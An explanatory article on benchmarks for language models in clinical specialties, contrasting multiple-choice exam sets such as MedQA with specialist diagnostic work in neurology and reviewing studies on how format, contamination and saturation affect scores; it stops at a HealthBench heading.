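# Benchmarks for language models in clinical specialties, and how they differ from medical exam questions

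## What medical exam questions test, and what a specialist does

A benchmark for a clinical specialty tests how well a language model does the work of one branch of medicine, such as neurology or cardiology. A language model is a computer program, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models' results can be compared. Medicine has come to rely on such tests, and Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*: benchmarks cost little to run at scale, other teams can repeat them, and doctors who have sat a licensing exam immediately understand what a pass means. Their literature search up to August 2025 found 39 medical benchmarks, of which they classed 21 as tests of knowledge,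 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture.

Most of the scores reported in the news come from knowledge tests, particularly exam question sets. These benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing or specialist exams.

### Scoring a multiple-choice item

A multiple-choice item has a question, a short list of options and a key, which is the letter of the option the exam writers consider correct. The benchmark's operator sends the model the question and options, with an instruction to end its reply with the word "Answer" and a letter. A short script finds the letter and compares it with the key. A match scores one point and anything else scores zero. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions, so 1,205 matches on 1,273 questions gives 94.7%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

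Whatever the model writes before the letter has no effect on the score. As Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large*, a model may reason through the case, recognise the right option when it appears, or remember the question from its training, and it gets the same point each way. (When they withheld the options, the mean accuracy of their fourteen models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.)

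Even this simple rule leaves choices that affect the score. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard puts Command R+ last, with 2.65%. That is about a tenth of what guessing would score, so it can hardly reflect medical knowledge. Vals AI notes that the model struggled with the required format and sometimes left out the letter. The protocol also affects stronger models' scores. GPT-5.4 scored 92.07% in *MedPRMBench* (2026), where it was told to output only the letter, while Vals AI lists it at 96.09% on its highest reasoning setting. Readers comparing two published scores should first check that both teams asked the questions in the same way.

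### The main question sets

Three public datasets have come to define medical question answering for language models. They are MedQA, from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020); MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022); and PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019). The items in the last column are invented.

| Set | Source | Size | Answer | Invented item of the same kind |
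|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US medical licensing exam, real and mock papers | 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set | One of four options | A 31-year-old woman has lost weight and has a fast pulse, a fine tremor and bulging eyes. Antibodies against which target best explain her illness? (A) TSH receptor (B) Acetylcholine receptor (C) Mitochondria (D) Double-stranded DNA. Key: A |
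| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, and mock papers | 193,155 questions, 6,150 of them in the test set | One of four options | Lack of which vitamin causes scurvy? (A) A (B) B12 (C) C (D) D. Key: C |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | 1,000 questions with expert labels, 500 of them in the test set | Yes, no or maybe | Does early walking shorten the hospital stay after hip surgery? Abstract: patients who walked on the first day stayed 6 days on average, the others 8 (p = 0.01). Key: yes |

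MedQA also has 34,251 questions from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan, but a "MedQA score" in an English-language paper usually refers to the American part. The American questions average about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) and are this long because nearly all of them describe a patient. In the MedQA paper's samples of 100 questions from each part, 98 American questions did so, compared with 25 from mainland China. Such a short written patient case is called a vignette, and its writer has usually already selected the relevant facts. One American question describes a 57-year-old man with two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. His forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while his leg is stiff and his big toe turns upward when the doctor strokes the sole. The reader must choose which of five options is most likely associated with the cause, and the correct answer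 is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. This requires concluding that the man has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and then recalling which gene is linked to the inherited form. A reader who recognises the disease but forgets the gene gets no partial credit.

Questions in MedMCQA average fewer than 13 tokens, which leaves little room to describe a patient. Many ask for a single fact, though others ask for a diagnosis or a treatment. They cover 21 subjects. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that dental questions make up 19.56% of the test set and medicine 6.05%, so the overall score depends more on dentistry than on medicine. Pal and colleagues, who built MedMCQA, removed every question that relied on an image or a table, so it doesn't test reading a scan or an electrocardiogram. Their best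 model answered 47% correctly, while the top human candidates average about 90%. The answers to the official test set are not public, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from the validation set.

PubMedQA tests the reading of research results and is not an exam, though papers on medical models routinely report it with the other two. Each item gives the model a research paper's title, which is a question, and the abstract without its conclusion. The model must answer yes, no or maybe from that text. Two medical trainees labelled each item, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and discussed their disagreements. The useful range of scores is narrow, since answering "yes" every time scores 55.2% and a single human reader who could not see the conclusion scored 78.0%. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) attributes most of the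 errors that strong models still made to faulty labels in the set. Reading research is a real part of a doctor's work, but no item requires a decision about an individual patient.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) combines the three sets with others in a collection called MultiMedQA. It adds 1,089 medical and biological questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and three sets of questions from the public, LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA. HealthSearchQA is the largest of these three, with 3,375 health questions that people commonly type into a search engine. Questions such as how long a cold lasts have no answer key, so clinicians judged a sample of the answers. The model tested, Google's Flan-PaLM, had just set records on all four multiple-choice parts, but the clinicians found 61.9% of its long answers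 in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians.

Scores on MedQA rose quickly, from 36.7% for the best system of 2020 to 67.6% for Flan-PaLM in December 2022 and 85.4% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 in May 2023. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists a result of 96% from 2024. The pass mark for human candidates is about 60%. Vals AI has since retired the test because of saturation: almost every recent model scores above 95%, so the test no longer separates the leading models. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, scored 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

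### One patient as an exam item

Neurologists treat diseases of the brain, spinal cord, nerves and muscles. An invented patient shows how they think. Here she is in the form that MedQA uses:

> A 52-year-old woman has had increasing weakness and stiffness of both legs for three weeks. For two days she has been unable to empty her bladder. Four years ago she had treatment for breast cancer. Her arms are normal. Both legs are weak, with brisk reflexes, and stroking the soles makes both big toes turn upward. She cannot feel a pinprick below the navel. What is the most likely diagnosis?
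>
> (A) Diabetic neuropathy (B) Guillain–Barré syndrome (C) Compression of the spinal cord by a metastasis (D) Myasthenia gravis

The correct answer is C. A neurologist would normally work out which part of the nervous system is damaged, based on symptoms and signs, before naming the disorder. This is called localisation, and *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) describes it as a defining cognitive skill of the specialty. Weak legs can result from damage anywhere along the path from the brain through the spinal cord and the nerves to the muscles. Brisk reflexes and upturned toes point to the brain or the cord, since disease of the nerves in the limbs usually dulls the reflexes. That makes A and B unlikely. D is a disorder of the junction between nerve and muscle, and it does not cause loss of feeling. The normal arms and the border at the navel narrow the location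 to the thoracic cord, the part behind the chest.

The specialist then considers how quickly the symptoms developed. Symptoms that appear within minutes suggest a blocked or burst blood vessel, while those that build over hours or days suggest inflammation or infection. Progression over weeks suggests a growing mass that presses on nearby tissue, and progression over years suggests degeneration or an inherited disease. These rules of thumb change which causes the specialist considers most likely, but they have many exceptions. For example, a tumour that has grown unnoticed for months can make a vertebra collapse and paralyse someone in an afternoon.

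That list is the differential diagnosis, which ranks the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. For this woman, a metastasis from the old breast cancer comes first, above inflammation of the cord, an abscess and a benign tumour. Doctors also consider which conditions would be most harmful to miss, and pressure on the cord can leave a patient permanently unable to walk if it isn't relieved in time. So the next test is an urgent MRI scan. It covers the whole spine because metastases often sit at several levels and because the border on the skin can lie well below the damage.

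Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe this kind of thinking as a cycle in which a doctor forms hypotheses from the first findings, works out what each one predicts or which test would tell them apart, and gathers evidence until one stands out. If the scan were clean, the neurologist would go back to the list. A model can also get one step right and another wrong. Wunsch and Hier cite a test of OpenBioLLM, a model specialised in medicine, on 25 cases from a neurology textbook. The model often located the damage correctly but missed the cause, and only 38% of its diagnoses were right.

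### The same patient as a referral

Now suppose that she has seen her family doctor, and this letter reaches the neurology clinic:

> Thank you for seeing this 52-year-old teacher, who is having trouble with her legs. She has had diabetes for nine years and her feet tingle, so I suspect neuropathy. She has fallen twice on the stairs. Her back has bothered her on and off since her thirties, and a scan of the lower back in 2019 showed a small disc bulge. Last week I treated her for a urine infection, as she was passing small amounts all day. Her mother had a stroke at 81. She takes metformin, amlodipine and sertraline. Her reflexes were hard to assess because she was tense. Could you arrange nerve conduction studies?

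Nothing in the family doctor's letter is untrue, but it omits the breast cancer, which another hospital treated, and gives no start date for the leg trouble. It also lacks the two findings that located the damage, because nobody has yet stroked the soles of her feet or tested feeling on her trunk. The letter includes the bladder problem but mislabels it. A bladder that cannot empty may overflow a little at a time, which is easy to mistake for an infection.

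The extra facts are harder to deal with than the missing ones. The mother's stroke is irrelevant, and the old disc bulge very probably is too. The patient does have diabetes, which draws attention to the nerves in the feet. The metformin is also relevant, though less obviously, because years of taking it can lower vitamin B12, and a lack of B12 can damage the spinal cord, so B12 deficiency belongs on the differential. The requested nerve conduction studies measure the nerves in the limbs. After nine years of diabetes, the results might well be abnormal, which would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis while the pressure on the cord continued.

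A good neurologist would ask when the patient's weakness began and what other illnesses she has had, examine her again, and order a different test from the one in the letter. A language model cannot examine her and, as Wunsch and Hier stress, can reason only over what someone has recorded. The best reply to this letter therefore includes a list of what else to find out.

### What makes a benchmark a specialty benchmark

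A specialty benchmark is built to test the work of one clinical specialty, or of one disease area within it. The exam item and the letter differ in how much of that work they leave to be done. Whoever wrote the exam item had already taken the history, examined the patient, removed the distractions and narrowed the differential to four entries, so the model only had to choose one. The letter leaves most of that work to the reader. A set of neurology board exam questions is therefore still an exam question set rather than a specialty benchmark, even though every question is about neurology.

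Many test formats fall between an exam question and clinical practice. A benchmark might keep the vignette but remove the options, so that the model has to produce its own ranked list of diagnoses. It might use real hospital notes with the irrelevant details left in, or release findings only when the model asks for them. Each of these changes makes the test more like the clinic and harder to mark. For example, a model might reply, "This may be the spinal cord. Check feeling on the trunk, ask about past cancer, and arrange an urgent MRI of the whole spine." That reply might save the patient's ability to walk without committing to a diagnosis, but a script that looks for a letter from A to D would give it no marks.

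## Why a high exam score does not show specialist diagnostic ability

Exam boards have spent decades refining licensing exams as tests of people, and researchers have compared doctors' scores on the American exam with their later careers. Candidates who pass have also spent years on hospital wards, so examiners can test a sample of their knowledge and trust their training for much of the rest. A language model is trained on medical text but has no ward experience. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that these exams serve the same purpose for models as for people.

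Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can measure depression or intelligence directly, so psychologists collect several kinds of evidence about a test. For the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s, they compared scores with diagnoses made by other methods. They also checked how well it covered the nine official criteria for depression, and one study found that it captured six, partly covered two and missed agitation. Alaa and colleagues want the same kind of evidence for medical benchmarks, starting with whether models that score higher also diagnose real patients better. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak links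 between tasks and the abilities they stand for lead to poorly supported claims.

There are several reasons to doubt that a MedQA score measures diagnostic skill. Researchers have tested most of them by changing one feature of the questions and retesting the same models.

### The correct answer is among the options

A neurologist who sees the 52-year-old woman with weak legs has to think of a metastasis without a list of options. A model taking the exam version only has to check whether "compression of the spinal cord by a metastasis" fits the vignette, or rule out the other three options.

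Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, used 2,000 vignettes from 12 specialties, including neurology, and 1,800 of them came from MedQA. Four models diagnosed the patients in several formats. When a model had no answer options, it wrote a diagnosis in its own words. An automatic grader, a language model that scores other models' answers, then decided whether the diagnosis matched the disease in the key, allowing for synonyms.

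| Model | Vignette, four options | Conversation, four options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

Removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 48.6%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If GPT-4 could name 48.6% of the diagnoses unaided and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 61% with four options. Its actual score implies that it picked correctly in about two thirds of the cases it could not solve unaided, so the options must have given it a lot of information. The fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested lost a similar amount without options, 31 points on average. Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options,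 and every model they tested did worse as the number grew.

The free-text scores may be a little too low because CRAFT-MD's grader could only answer yes or no. A model that wrote "spinal cord compression" without mentioning the metastasis might have scored zero, even though a neurologist would act on that answer immediately.

### The facts are already selected

In CRAFT-MD's conversations, another language model plays the patient, using the vignette to answer questions in everyday language. The model under test starts from the patient's complaint and asks about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it is confident, then picks an option or names a disease. With the four options still available, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 62.7%, and Johri and colleagues saw similar declines in each of the 12 specialties.

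Two further formats help explain the 19-point drop. When GPT-4 had to choose a diagnosis from the patient's opening statement alone, it scored 52.0%, so asking questions raised its score by almost 11 points. When it instead received a one-paragraph summary of the finished conversation, containing only what the patient had revealed, it scored 66.9%. Roughly 4 of the 19 points were therefore lost because GPT-4 had to piece facts together across many turns, and the other 15 because facts never came up or became less precise in everyday language.

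Better questions would have brought out some of those facts, but a patient could not have supplied all of them. Exam vignettes often include examination findings and test results, and the instructions to the model mentioned neither. The woman with weak legs can say that she keeps falling, but not that her reflexes are brisk or that her big toes turn upward. The fall to 62.7% therefore reflects both poor history-taking and the lack of a physical examination, which is a severe loss for a neurologist. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with neurosurgical board questions and added structured access to objective clinical data. Accuracy again fell from vignettes to conversations, but it improved when the models had that access. A conversational benchmark for neurology needs to provide similar access, or models will lose marks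 for missing signs that they had no way to look for.

Written records tend to contain too much information. Alaa and colleagues used software to pick out the medical concepts in MedQA vignettes and in real doctors' notes. The notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. MedQA also focused more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the notes did.

CRAFT-MD's four models are now old, but newer models still perform worse in long exchanges. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real conversations in which patients ask physicians follow-up questions. By the second follow-up, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial performance and Claude Haiku had lost 27.5%. The paper suggests that models trained to give comprehensive first answers then stick to those answers and fill the gaps with assumptions. These scores rate replies to patients rather than diagnoses, so they are not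 directly comparable with CRAFT-MD's.

### One option is always right

Exam candidates know that one of the options is correct. Doctors can't assume this about the diagnoses they are considering, and sometimes they should conclude that they don't yet know enough. Gong and colleagues checked 18 knowledge benchmarks for questions where "insufficient information" was a valid answer, and found them in only three.

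In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In the woman's case, the remaining options would be diabetic neuropathy, Guillain–Barré syndrome and myasthenia gravis. A model that correctly locates the damage in the spinal cord should reject all three, but one that picks the most familiar match might choose Guillain–Barré syndrome, which also causes increasing weakness in the legs.

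All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were DeepSeek-R1, which went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, which went from 65 to 54. The other four each answered 18 to 26 fewer questions correctly, and the weakest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model which truly reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, and that the drop therefore suggests pattern matching. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and someone who takes this wording literally may settle for the least bad option. A clinician's check rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests that another option was often still defensible. No doctors took the altered test, so it's unclear how many marks a person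 would lose. The sample is also small, and the two reasoning models' losses differ by only five questions. Even so, a model that loses 26 of 68 questions is probably relying heavily on the options. Being able to reject the suggested answers matters in the clinic too, since the only diagnosis suggested in the family doctor's letter was wrong.

Marking a single correct answer also doesn't show how well a model considers alternative diagnoses. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, cites a study called PrIME-LLM in which 21 models failed on 9–39% of final diagnoses but on 80–100% of differential diagnoses. Patel concludes that models settle on an answer too early. This may be right, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the differential diagnoses were marked. If a list of possible conditions counts as a failure when one is missing, a model could produce useful lists and still fail nearly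 every time.

### Remembered questions and other shortcuts

MedQA's questions and answers have been public since 2020, and language models are trained on large amounts of public text. Some models were therefore probably trained on part of the test, which is known as contamination. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score then overstates how well it would do with a new patient.

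Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has memorised test questions. Johri and colleagues used a detector called MELD, which gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. They found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised their vignettes. This is limited evidence, because MELD's positive results are reliable but the amount of memorised text it misses is unknown. A model may also have learned from a question which answer goes with a set of findings, without being able to reproduce the question itself. To try to prevent this, newer benchmarks use newly written cases or keep the answers private.

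Bedi and colleagues' altered questions are a poor test for contamination. "None of the other answers" took the place of the correct option, so a model that had memorised only the letter would still have scored the point. A model that had memorised the original wording would have had a strong hint to choose the new option, because that wording was missing. The questions are better at exposing another shortcut, which is to choose the option that most resembles what usually accompanies the findings in the vignette.

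Models can also answer questions correctly by using clues that have little to do with the patient. In the stress tests of *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), leading models often guessed the right answer with key parts of the input removed, yet small changes to the prompt could cause errors. They also wrote convincing but flawed explanations. If a model can answer a question about a scan without seeing the scan, its correct answer is no evidence that it can read scans. A plausible explanation doesn't show this either, since a model can write one for an image it never received.

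Other researchers add misleading text to exam questions instead of removing information. BiasMedQA adds text to MedQA's test questions that invites a known error of judgement, and Gong and colleagues report that this lowered performance by 10–26%. Referral letters often contain similar text. For example, a family doctor might write "so I suspect neuropathy", and the specialist has to take that suggestion seriously without assuming it is right.

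Some stress tests adapt to the model being tested. MCML (2026), a German research institute, describes one that its members published in *Nature Health*, in which even the strongest models frequently failed. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but its failure rate does not estimate how often a model would go wrong with ordinary patients, because the testers are looking for cases where the model fails.

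### Scores have reached the ceiling

MedQA is also saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to help anyone choose between them. A model that scores 95% has missed about 64 of the 1,273 test questions. The margin of error on that score is roughly 1.2 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 96% may be no better.

Errors in the answer key also matter more at high scores. They make little difference to a model that misses 400 questions, but they could account for a sizeable share of the misses when only 64 remain. If any answer in the key is wrong, a model can reach 100% only by giving the same wrong answer.

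A saturated test also doesn't show how models differ on tasks it doesn't cover. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including clinical decision support, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. Diagnosis is only one part of clinical decision support, so two models with the same MedQA score could differ widely in the other four categories.

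### How large is the gap between knowledge and practice?

Gong and colleagues' review of 39 benchmarks quantifies the difference between exams and clinical work. It reports accuracies of 84–90% on knowledge benchmarks and 45–69% on practice benchmarks, and describes the difference as a gap of 39–45 percentage points. The review's detailed results show that the same models did not take both kinds of test, although people who cite these figures often treat them as a drop in the same models' performance.

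| Benchmark | Task | What the percentage counts | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions | Correct letters | GPT-4 | 78.6% |
| MedMCQA | Exam questions | Correct letters | GPT-4 | 72.4% |
| DiagnosisArena | Difficult cases from medical journals | Cases with the right first diagnosis | o3-mini | 45.8% |
| MedAgentBench | Tasks in a simulated hospital record system | Completed tasks | Claude 3.5 | 69.7% |
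| HealthBench | Conversations about health | Points earned on a rubric (a list of scored criteria) | o3 | 60% |
| CSEDB | Open clinical questions | Accuracy | Average of six models | 54.7% |

Both exam scores come from GPT-4, but none of the individual practice scores do. The percentages also measure different things. A HealthBench score of 60% means that a model earned 60% of the available points, which it could do without getting any conversation completely right or completely wrong. An exam score is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so the difference between the two scores has no clear meaning.

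The gap of 39–45 points comes from subtracting only the lowest practice score, 45%, from the exam scores of 84% and 90%. With the highest practice score, 69%, the gap is 15–21 points. The headline exam range of 84–90% also doesn't match the detailed results, in which no exam set reaches 80%.

A low score can also mean that the cases are hard. According to the review, practising physicians averaged 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases, so the model that scored 45.8% did more than twice as well. The review's most alarming figure, 40–50% on safety, comes from CSEDB alone, where the six models averaged 54.7% overall and MedGPT, a specialised medical model, reached 91.2%. Gong and colleagues report low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks, but still call the gap "definitive evidence" that exam scores mislead.

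There is probably still a gap. Ren and colleagues ran a range of models under the same conditions on several benchmarks, including MR-Bench, which they built from real hospital data. They too found that accuracy on clinical decisions was well below exam level, even for advanced models. Differences between models therefore can't explain the gap they found, though MR-Bench's cases may still be harder than exam cases. Measuring the effect of format requires giving the same model the same cases as static questions and in conversation, as CRAFT-MD does. *AutoMedic* (2025) includes this comparison in its scoring by calculating how much accuracy each model loses in conversation. GPT-4's 19-point drop in CRAFT-MD was measured this way, but Gong and colleagues' figure of 39–45 points was not.

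### Do exam scores predict performance on hospital records?

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA against clinical practice. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which doctors listed it under "Assessment and Plan". They then compared how seven models did on the exam questions and on the matched patients. The first three columns below show their results. The last is calculated from the other three, assuming that every question has the same number of patients.

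| Model | MedQA | All matched patients | Patients whose MedQA question the model got right | Patients whose question it got wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
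| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

MedQA was a poor guide for choosing a model here. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the records. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation between exam and record scores, but across these seven models it works out to about −0.06, which is practically none. GPT-4 lowers the correlation because it often gave no answer on the real notes. Without GPT-4 it is still only about 0.18, and neither figure is precise with so few models.

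Within a single model, the exam questions were more informative than Alaa and colleagues allow. They found that models were only slightly more accurate on patients whose question they got right than on all patients. But the second group contains the first, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. It is better to compare patients whose question the model got right with those whose question it got wrong. PMY MedLlama correctly diagnosed 45% of the first group and about 9% of the second, and four of the seven models did at least twice as well on the first group. Part of this difference must be because some diseases are easy in any format. Even so, a model's mistakes on an exam can point to topics on which it is likely to fail with patients.

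Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was crude, because it counted two cases as similar if they shared an answer. An exam question might ask which drug to start in a newly diagnosed diabetic, while the matched note might list metformin only because the patient has taken it for years. Better matching could raise or lower the agreement. They therefore propose that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the resulting validity scores, so that no patient data would leave the hospital.

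They also discuss the view that benchmarks are the wrong tool, and that researchers should instead run trials of how a model affects doctors' decisions. Trials can measure this effect, which no benchmark can, but they require a hospital willing to build the model into its systems, and most researchers don't have one. A benchmark is also much easier to repeat each time a new model appears.

### What exam scores are still useful for

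A low exam score is more informative than a high one. Harvard Medical School's summary of CRAFT-MD describes all four models as doing well on exam-style questions, but LLaMA-2-7b scored 39.5%, far below the human pass mark of about 60%. In conversation, without answer options, it correctly diagnosed one patient in fifteen. A model that can't pick the right answer from four options when given all the facts is very unlikely to succeed when it has to gather the facts and produce the answer itself. Exam questions are therefore an easy way to rule out models that lack basic knowledge.

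Exam scores can also rank models correctly when the scores are far apart. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second in all four formats in the table, and Mistral-v2-7b always scored at least as high as LLaMA-2-7b. This seems to conflict with the hospital records, where a model's exam rank was a poor guide to its rank with patients. However, CRAFT-MD used the same patients in every format, and its models' exam scores spanned more than 40 points, compared with 26 among the models that Alaa and colleagues tested. A lead of a few points is an unreliable basis for choosing between models, particularly on a saturated test.

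Standard tests can also correct mistaken assumptions about products. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. A hospital might well have expected the opposite. The clinical tools were designed for looking things up, so the result may not apply to that use, but anyone who claims that a specialised product must know more medicine now needs to show evidence for it.

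Some of the weaknesses in the older experiments have probably shrunk. The two reasoning models that Bedi and colleagues tested lost 6 and 11 correct answers, while the others lost at least 18, and reasoning models have since become standard. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for relevant context, the skill CRAFT-MD's conversations were meant to test, among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant. But this is the company's own account of its product, and it doesn't give a current model's accuracy on CRAFT-MD's patients, which can't be inferred from GPT-4's 62.7%. Measuring it would not take long, since Johri and colleagues estimated that 10,000 conversations take two to three days of computing and about 16 hours of experts' time.

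## Checking whether a specialty already has a usable benchmark

A neurology department that wants better evidence than an exam score may not have to write its own test. The large public sets might already contain enough neurology, or another team might have published a neurology benchmark. To find out, the department has to count the neurology items in the large sets and check what tasks they test, then search for dedicated neurology benchmarks and try to run them. It also has to check clinical benchmarks that cover many specialties, because a good one could make a specialty test unnecessary.

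### Counting the items: dementia

In *ADRD-Bench*, Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues (2026) counted how many questions in 12 public datasets concern Alzheimer's disease and related dementias (ADRD), which affected more than 57 million people in 2021. They searched for the keywords "Alzheimer's", "Dementia", "ADRD" and "AD". The last four datasets in the table require free-text answers.

| Set | Task | Items | Dementia items | Share |
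|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Exam questions | 193,155 | 1,148 | 0.59% |
| MedQA | Exam questions | 12,723 | 98 | 0.77% |
| HEAD-QA | Exam questions | 6,765 | 41 | 0.61% |
| MedBullets | Exam questions | 616 | 12 | 1.95% |
| MedCalc-Bench | Medical calculations | 11,000 | 112 | 1.02% |
| MEDEC | Finding errors in clinical notes | 3,360 | 29 | 0.86% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 12 | 1.20% |
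| MedHallu | Spotting fabricated answers | 1,000 | 12 | 1.20% |
| MedDialog | Conversations between patients and doctors | 181,122 | 909 | 0.50% |
| HealthBench | Conversations about health | 5,000 | 46 | 0.92% |
| MedicationQA | Questions about medicines | 690 | 3 | 0.43% |
| MEDIQA | Health questions | 383 | 50 | 13.05% |

Eleven of the 12 sets give dementia less than 3% of their items, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that current testing largely leaves it out. The percentages are weak evidence for this, because medicine covers so many diseases that even a balanced set would give dementia only a small share. The number of items matters more for measuring a model. MEDIQA has by far the highest share but only 50 dementia questions, while MedMCQA's 0.59% comes to 1,148.

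MedQA's 98 dementia questions come from all of its American questions, but researchers report scores on the 1,273 test questions, about ten of which would be about dementia if the proportion is the same. MedHallu takes its questions from PubMedQA, so the 12 dementia items in each are probably the same 12.

A keyword search can also count the wrong questions. "AD" can mean atopic dermatitis or autosomal dominant as well as Alzheimer's disease, and a question about a broken hip may mention in passing that the patient has dementia. A search can miss questions that describe a disease without naming it. For example, searching for "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" would probably miss MedQA's question about the man with a wasted forearm.

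### Counting the items: neurology

Searching for a few keywords won't find all of a specialty's questions. For *A multi-agent approach to neurological clinical reasoning*, Sorka, Gorenshtein and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model sort the 1,273 MedQA test questions, and two of them checked the result by hand. They found 155 neurological questions, about 12% of the test.

Checking the questions the model selected removes those that don't belong but doesn't find any it missed, so anyone repeating the count should also read a random sample of the rejected questions. If two out of 100 turned out to be neurological, the model would have missed about 22 of the 1,118 it rejected.

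### Looking at what the items ask for

MedQA has 155 neurology questions, which is enough for a rough neurology score, but only about ten on dementia, which is too few for a separate one. The neurology questions have the same weaknesses as the rest of MedQA, so adding more would not show a department how a model handles a referral letter.

The next step is to read a sample of the items and note what each one requires. A neurologist could record whether the item describes a patient, whether the model has to work out where the damage is, and whether it must produce a diagnosis or only recognise one. The number of relevant items can differ greatly from the raw count. When Zhao and colleagues checked by hand for questions about the work of relatives and aides who care for people with dementia day to day, they found seven. A family that wants to know what to do when a patient becomes agitated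 at night would learn almost nothing from a model's score on the other items.

Free-text items are also scarcer than they first appear. The four free-text sets contain 1,008 dementia items, but 909 of them come from MedDialog, whose conversations include a doctor's reply rather than a reference answer that specialists have agreed on.

### Finding dedicated tests and running them

A search for dedicated tests should use the names of individual diseases as well as the specialty, since a benchmark for epilepsy or stroke may not mention neurology in its title. The search also has to be recent. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) collected 388 medical benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026, and 370 of them appeared in 2025 or 2026, so a literature review from the end of 2024 would have missed nearly all of them.

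Only 104 of the 388 benchmarks came with enough material for another team to run them directly. Another 111 had some of this material, 80 had restricted or conditional access, and 93 had no public material. A department should try to obtain the cases, reference answers and scoring instructions before it counts a published test as available.

The collaboration screened candidate benchmarks against six criteria, which also work for a single specialty. A benchmark has to address a real healthcare need, have a medically sound basis for its answers, and be available on terms that allow its use. It should also add something that other tests lack, reflect current guidelines with safeguards against contamination, and separate better models from worse ones. A language model helped with the screening, and people reviewed its work. The collaboration excluded benchmarks generated entirely by AI.

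Eight candidates passed. The team then ran the same eight models on each one, including both flagship and smaller models so that a good test ought to show differences. It rejected any test on which the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or on which the eight scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. Three benchmarks failed the first rule and HealthBench failed the second, which left four.

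The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but a department can apply them quickly to learn whether a test can still help it choose a model. ADRD-Bench, for example, would fail the first rule on its main set of recycled questions, where at least three models scored above 91%. The second rule is less reliable for a small specialty subset, because with few items chance alone spreads the scores.

### HealthBench

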